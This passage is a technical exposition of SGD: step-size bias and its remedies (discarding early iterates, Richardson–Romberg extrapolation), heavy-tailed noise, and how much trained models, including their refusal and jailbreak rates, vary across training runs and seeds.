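| 0.005 | 0.13 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.53 | 67% |
| 0.0226 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 74% |

Even the best step size, 0.0226, gives an interval that misses the optimum in a fifth of runs. If training started to the right of the optimum, the two effects would partly cancel, but a trainer doesn't know in advance which side it will start on.

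### Discarding early iterates or combining two runs

One remedy is to leave the early iterates out of the average. The effect of the starting point then falls exponentially with the number of discarded steps, so the trainer can use a smaller step size to reduce the shift. Keslin and Wu prove that both effects vanish as n grows if η = n^(−a), with a between ½ and 1, and the number of discarded steps is of order (ln n)/η. In the example, using a step size of 0.004 and discarding 1,200 steps before the 10,000 retained ones reduces the two effects combined to about 0.14 standard errors, so the interval covers the optimum in about 95% of runs.

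The other remedy, Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, runs SGD at step sizes η and 2η and combines the results as

2θ(η) − θ(2η)

The long-run means of the two runs are about θ⋆ + ηv and θ⋆ + 2ηv. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 2θ⋆ + 2ηv − θ⋆ − 2ηv = θ⋆, so the leading shift cancels and only higher-order terms remain. This allows larger steps, with a between ⅓ and ½, which eventually make the effect of the starting point negligible without discarding anything.

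That can take a very long run. The starting point adds an error proportional to 1/η to the average, so the combination has an error proportional to 2/η − 1/(2η) = 1.5/η, 1.5 times the error in a single run at η. In the example with a = 0.4, the starting point still moves the estimate by 0.76 standard errors after 10,000 steps and by 0.48 after a million. Discarding early iterates therefore helps here too.

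Both runs should use the same examples in the same order. Their averages then contain almost the same noise, −H⁻¹ times the average gradient noise, so subtracting one average from twice the other leaves a single copy of that noise, and the covariance stays at H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n. If the runs are independent, the noise doesn't cancel. The variances add with squared weights, which makes the covariance 2² + 1² = 5 times as large and the intervals √5, or about 2.2, times as wide.

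Keslin and Wu tested the cancellation on a regularised logistic regression with 12,000 simulated runs of 262,144 steps each. Extrapolation reduced the mean of √n times the average error by 0.22298, close to the predicted 0.22335. The runs started at the optimum, so the experiment tested whether extrapolation removes the shift but not how the starting point affects the result.

A third run can also cancel the η² term. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that the long-run mean differs from θ⋆ by a term in η, a term in η² and a remainder of order η^(5/2). For step sizes η, 2η and 3η, the combination 3θ(η) − 3θ(2η) + θ(3η) removes the first two terms. If the runs were independent, this combination would multiply the covariance by 19.

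In their simulations, such intervals became reliable only after many steps. In linear regression, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 19% to 29% of runs after 5,000 steps, and in 90% to 95% after 100,000. Linear regression has no shift to remove, so the starting point is a likely cause of the poor early coverage. In logistic regression, coverage was still 17% to 25% after 50,000 steps and reached about 90% only after a million.

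### When the expected squared distance is infinite

All these intervals require a finite variance, but multiplicative noise can make the variance infinite. For example, one-pass SGD on a linear model with one parameter, standard Gaussian inputs and some label noise has a finite long-run variance only for step sizes below 2/3.

At η = 0.7, each step multiplies the expected squared distance by 1.07 and label noise adds to it, so it grows without limit. The iterates still settle into a fixed long-run distribution. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηx², whose expected absolute value is only 0.81, so the distance between two runs that see the same examples from different starting points shrinks by 19% per step on average. Most inputs shrink the error, but an occasional large one multiplies it several times, and a series of large inputs can move the parameter very far from the optimum.

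Li and colleagues prove by contradiction that this distribution has an infinite second moment. If the second moment were finite, one more step would leave it unchanged, but the step multiplies it by at least 1 and then adds a positive term from the label noise. At η = 0.7, the probability of an error larger than r falls roughly like r^(−1.87), which is too slow for a finite variance because that requires an exponent below −2.

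A variance computed from such a run is always finite, so the problem is easy to miss, but the computed value keeps jumping upwards as the run gets longer and never settles. Error bars can also be unreliable below the limit. At η = 0.5, the true variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, so estimates of the variance converge slowly.

Averaging still helps when the gradient noise has infinite variance, but less than when the variance is finite. If the probability of noise larger than r falls like r^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, Li and colleagues show under further conditions that the error of the average shrinks roughly like n^(−(1−1/α)) and approaches a non-Gaussian distribution with heavy tails. For α = 1.5, taking a hundred times as many steps reduces the error by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 when the variance is finite.

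### Intervals that do not need a finite variance

The gradients themselves can also have infinite variance, for example when label errors are occasionally enormous. Reducing the step size does not make their variance finite. *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (2026) calculates how likely the last iterate is to be far from the solution in this case.

Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, construct intervals that work whether or not the variance is finite and don't require the trainer to know α. They use decaying step sizes and divide the error of the average by the root mean square length of the gradients in the same run. A huge gradient increases both quantities, so the unknown scale of the noise cancels. To find how large this ratio usually gets, they do many short runs of SGD and compare the average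 from each with the average from the full run.

They tested the method on linear regression with five parameters, a million examples and label errors with α = 1.5. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true values in 94% to 97% of runs, depending on the length of the short runs. The intervals were at least 40 times as wide as with Gaussian label errors. With Gaussian errors, coverage fell to about 86% when the short runs were longest, because there were too few ratios to estimate the upper tail.

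Blanchet and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 448 features from an image classifier with fixed parameters. Their method's average coverage was 95.45%, compared with 92.05% for an existing method that assumes finite variance. They chose the length of the short runs by comparing coverage in this experiment, which favours their method. Someone with only one training run could not make that comparison.

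### Why these intervals do not carry over to deep networks

The guarantees above assume a single minimum with known behaviour around it, and most also require the loss to curve upwards in every direction there. A loss like θ⁴ has a single minimum but is flatter than a quadratic around it, so H is zero there and H⁻¹ does not exist. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, show that the long-run spread for such a loss is proportional to η^(1/4) instead of η^(1/2), and that the long-run distribution of the iterates is not Gaussian. A tenfold smaller step therefore reduces the spread by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 3.2 on a quadratic.

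A deep network usually has many solutions, often with flat directions between them, so these guarantees do not apply to its parameters. Even the average of the parameters may be meaningless, because the average of two solutions need not be a solution. In the two-factor model with loss ½(uv − 1)², the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both fit the data exactly, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.16. If label noise makes the parameters drift along the set of solutions, batch means measure the drift as well as the scatter, and the centre of the interval keeps moving.

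Researchers have extended batch means to some non-convex problems, as Wei and colleagues note, but an interval still needs a definite point to cover. Blanchet and colleagues suggest building intervals around one local minimum, provided training stays near it. With heavy-tailed noise, a single large gradient can break that condition by moving the parameters towards another minimum. Their image experiment avoids this problem because it trains only the final logistic layer, whose loss is convex when the features are fixed. The resulting intervals describe uncertainty in that layer but not in the network that produced the features.

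## Differences between training runs and the reliability of trained models

Two deep networks can have very different parameters and still compute the same function, so error bars on individual parameters mean little. A trainer can instead repeat the training and compare the resulting models' predictions. The spread of these predictions shows how much of a model's behaviour is due to chance.

### The expected distance between two runs

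Let θ and θ′ be the final parameters of two independent runs of the same procedure, with mean m and covariance matrix C. Their difference is (θ − m) − (θ′ − m). In its expected squared M-norm, the cross term is zero because the runs are independent, and each of the other two terms equals tr(MC). Therefore

E‖θ − θ′‖²_M = 2 tr(MC)

In the earlier example with a steep and a flat direction, the noise floor at η = 0.1 is 0.555, so the squared distance between two long runs averages 1.11.

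The formula measures only how much runs differ from each other, so runs can give similar results and all be wrong. In the four-label problem, runs that repeatedly draw from the same recorded labels with steps of 1/t all converge to the same wrong value. If each run had its own four labels, C would include the variance of the labels, and the squared distance between runs would average σ²/2.

### Why distance between parameters misleads

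Consider a small network that computes

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If w₁ = a₁ = 1 and w₂ = a₂ = −1, then f(x) = x. Swapping the two hidden units reverses the sign of all four parameters, which moves them a squared distance of 16 but leaves f unchanged. As in the two-factor model, the average of the two solutions is not a solution, since all its parameters and outputs are zero.

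The units in hidden layers of widths d₁, …, d_L can be put in d₁! × … × d_L! equivalent orders, as *Model Merging* (2026) points out. For three layers of 512 units, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts this number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also describes a rescaling symmetry like that of the two-factor model. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. In the small network, changing w₁ and a₁ from 1 and 1 to 1,000 and 0.001 moves the parameters a squared distance of about a million without changing any output.

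The formula for two runs still holds for such networks, but the mean m is no longer a useful reference point. The random starting parameters for all hidden units in a layer usually come from the same distribution, so the mean over runs gives every unit in the layer the same weights.

Ainsworth and colleagues reorder one network's units to bring its parameters as close as possible to another's. Finding the best order is computationally hard for networks with more than two layers, so they improve one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, this left no loss barrier on the straight line between two independently trained residual networks. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight line without a barrier.

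### Distance between predictions

A more useful measure averages the squared difference in predictions over new inputs:

E_x[(f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x))²]

For a linear model, the squared difference between two runs' predictions, averaged over inputs, is the squared H-norm of θ − θ′, where θ and θ′ are the runs' parameters and H is the curvature matrix of the expected loss. At any one input, the expected squared difference between the two predictions is twice the variance of the prediction, by the same argument as for the parameters.

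Language models output a probability for every possible next token, so researchers often compare them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If only two words are possible, and the models give the first word probabilities of 90% and 60%, it is 0.23.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used this measure on models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They compared five runs at each of five sizes and found four phases:

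| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Words that depend on the context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | The same, with more stable use of context |

The loss fell throughout training, even while the runs moved apart. The models were close together at the start because they all made the same poor predictions, and later each improved in a different way. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, runs could finish farther apart than they had started.

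### How much scores vary between runs

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, repeatedly trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 200 million tokens. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs that varied both the initial parameters and the data order, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources had independent effects, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation, but five runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval around 0.0082 of about 0.005 to 0.024.

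Training runs with similar average accuracy can give different answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares ten runs at each model size, using the collection from which Fehlauer and colleagues took their models. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but at the end of training, agreement on individual multiple-choice answers had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and only those two had sudden spikes in the loss.

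Benchmark accuracy can vary much more between training runs than the loss does. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed. Perplexity, a measure based on the loss, was relatively stable.

Results on "pre-pretraining", in which a model learns an artificial language before ordinary text, show that variation between training runs can depend on the model's size and the test used. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), the method sometimes helped a 154-million-parameter model in one run and hurt it in another with an identical setup. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that it raised the average benchmark score of a three-billion-parameter model by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three runs,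 but its effect on a grammar test in the same runs ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

Fine-tuning results can vary even more between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and its mean scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. All three models still reasoned in Greek, so the seed affected accuracy much more than the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to produce.

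To detect a difference Δ between two methods with 90% probability at the 5% significance level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each method needs about

n = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 4.4 points, their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need 11 runs per method, and an effect of 3.2 points would need 40. But they estimated σ from only three runs, one of which was much worse than the others, so these numbers are themselves very uncertain.

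### Real differences and test-set luck

A model can score well because it is better or because the test happens to contain inputs it gets right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated these two causes by training the same image classifier 60,000 times. Suppose a fraction εᵢ of runs misclassifies test image i. If errors on different images were independent, the variance of accuracy on n images would be

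(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance and multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). This gives an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy on the whole population of images varies between runs. Jordan also applies the method to fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with 1,000 runs for each of two model sizes. Standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation | Real share of the variance |
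|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-Base fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

For the fully trained image classifier, only about a twentieth of the variance in test accuracy between runs reflects real differences in overall quality. Real differences are much larger when training is short or unstable, or when the test data is unlike the training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

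Models of equal quality can make different predictions. Jordan's figures imply that on about 420 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one of two fully trained models is right and the other is wrong. Most of these differences cancel, so the total number of images each model gets right typically differs by only about 21.

### Safety-relevant behaviour and rare inputs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same ordinary instructions and tested it on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between about 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Randomness in generating the answers caused part of this difference. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every setting they tested with these instructions,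 so the direction of the effect was more reliable than its size.

Two models with the same average refusal rate may also fail on different requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared 150 models that had received the same kind of safety training. The rates at which models failed to refuse each prompt correlated at 0.98 between models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data. Repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of 0.84, so recording the seed is not enough to reproduce a model's behaviour.

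In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when the same facts are worded differently. The pretrained model mattered most for these biases too. An experiment that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss this source of variation.

Average loss is a poor measure of such differences because it gives rare inputs little weight. If the loss rises by Δ on a fraction p of tokens, the average rises by only pΔ. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability 148 times lower than another model does, but only on one token in a thousand. Its loss on those tokens is higher by ln 148 ≈ 5, which raises the average loss by 0.005. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.008 between ordinary runs, so the average loss would not reveal the failure.

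### Judging a claim about a trained model

The following procedure separates the properties of a model from those of the method that produced it.

1. Decide whether the claim is about one model or a training method. For one model, test that model on more inputs. For a method, train several models.
2. Vary every source of randomness that the claim has to cover. These may include the initial parameters, data order, choice of training data, hardware, pretraining run and fine-tuning run.
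3. Measure the behaviour itself on individual inputs, including rare and unfamiliar ones, and record how often the runs disagree.
4. If the model generates answers at random, test each prompt several times. This separates variation in the answers from variation between models.
5. Choose the number of runs according to the smallest difference and the rarest kind of bad run that would matter.

It makes sense to repeat the stage of training that causes the most variation. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, testing one model gave an estimate of the training method's average failure rate with a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three models from separate pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points. Their estimates of how much each stage contributes to the variation suggest that fine-tuning a single pretrained model three times would reduce the error only to about 3 points.

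Repeating a run with different seeds also doesn't show the effect of settings that other trainers may choose differently. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting weights in a nine-layer image classifier. With SGD and a small step size, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% to 58.6% as the starting weights grew, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every setting. Well-tuned training with larger steps, momentum and weight decay removed the difference.

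The next table shows what a given number of runs can establish. The second column uses the formula above, which assumes σ is known and is therefore optimistic when there are few runs. The last column gives the highest rate of bad runs that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with observing no bad runs.

| Runs per method | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | Possible rate of bad runs if none occurred |
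|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 59 | 0.6 | 5% |

More runs make the average more precise, but they do not make the next model more typical. For K runs with standard deviation s, the earlier interval of mean ± t·s/√K covers only the average. If the results are roughly Gaussian, the interval for one further run is

mean ± t·s√(1 + 1/K)

For the five language-model runs by Kim and colleagues, the two 95% intervals are ±0.010 and ±0.025 around the mean loss. For the three Greek fine-tuning runs, the intervals are ±11 and ±22 points, so a fourth run's score is very hard to predict from those three.

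If runs vary little on a broad test, a single released model should score close to the average on it. But the model's success rate on a particular input can differ from the average across runs. For example, 36% of runs classified one image in Jordan's test set correctly, but each model gets that image either right or wrong every time.

Developers may also release the best of several runs, whose test score then partly reflects luck. When Jordan selected the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test images, those runs scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. A developer who selects a model this way should test it again on data not used to select it.

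### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. If two models predict f₁ and f₂, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by exactly

(f₁ − f₂)²/4

The average prediction of K independent runs of the same method has 1/K the variance of a single run's prediction. Any error in the method's mean prediction remains, so an ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members share.

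Kim and colleagues tested ensembles in a setting where training data were scarce and each model made many passes over them. Their best single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. They estimated that enlarging a single model indefinitely would reduce this to 3.43, while combining ever more 300-million-parameter models would reduce it to 3.34. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43.

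The main drawback of an ensemble is that running K models takes K times as much computation as running one. Distillation can reduce this computation by training one model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original data. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models with a combined loss of 3.32 into one with a loss of 3.36. The distilled model comes from a new training run, so it needs its own safety tests.

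Ensembles can also make errors more consistent. If 36% of runs classify an image correctly, a majority vote of three independent runs is correct only about 30% of the time, and a very large ensemble will almost always be wrong. An ensemble can therefore have a lower average error than a single run and still do worse on some inputs.

Averaging the weights produces a single model, which avoids the computation of running several, but it works only if the models are compatible. Kim and colleagues found that weight averaging did slightly better than an ensemble when the models had all continued training from the same pretrained model. When they averaged models from separate pretraining runs, benchmark performance was close to random. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) attributes such failures to differences in the order and scale of hidden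 units, and tests aligning both before averaging. Even after alignment, the averaged model can fail on inputs that the original models handled correctly.
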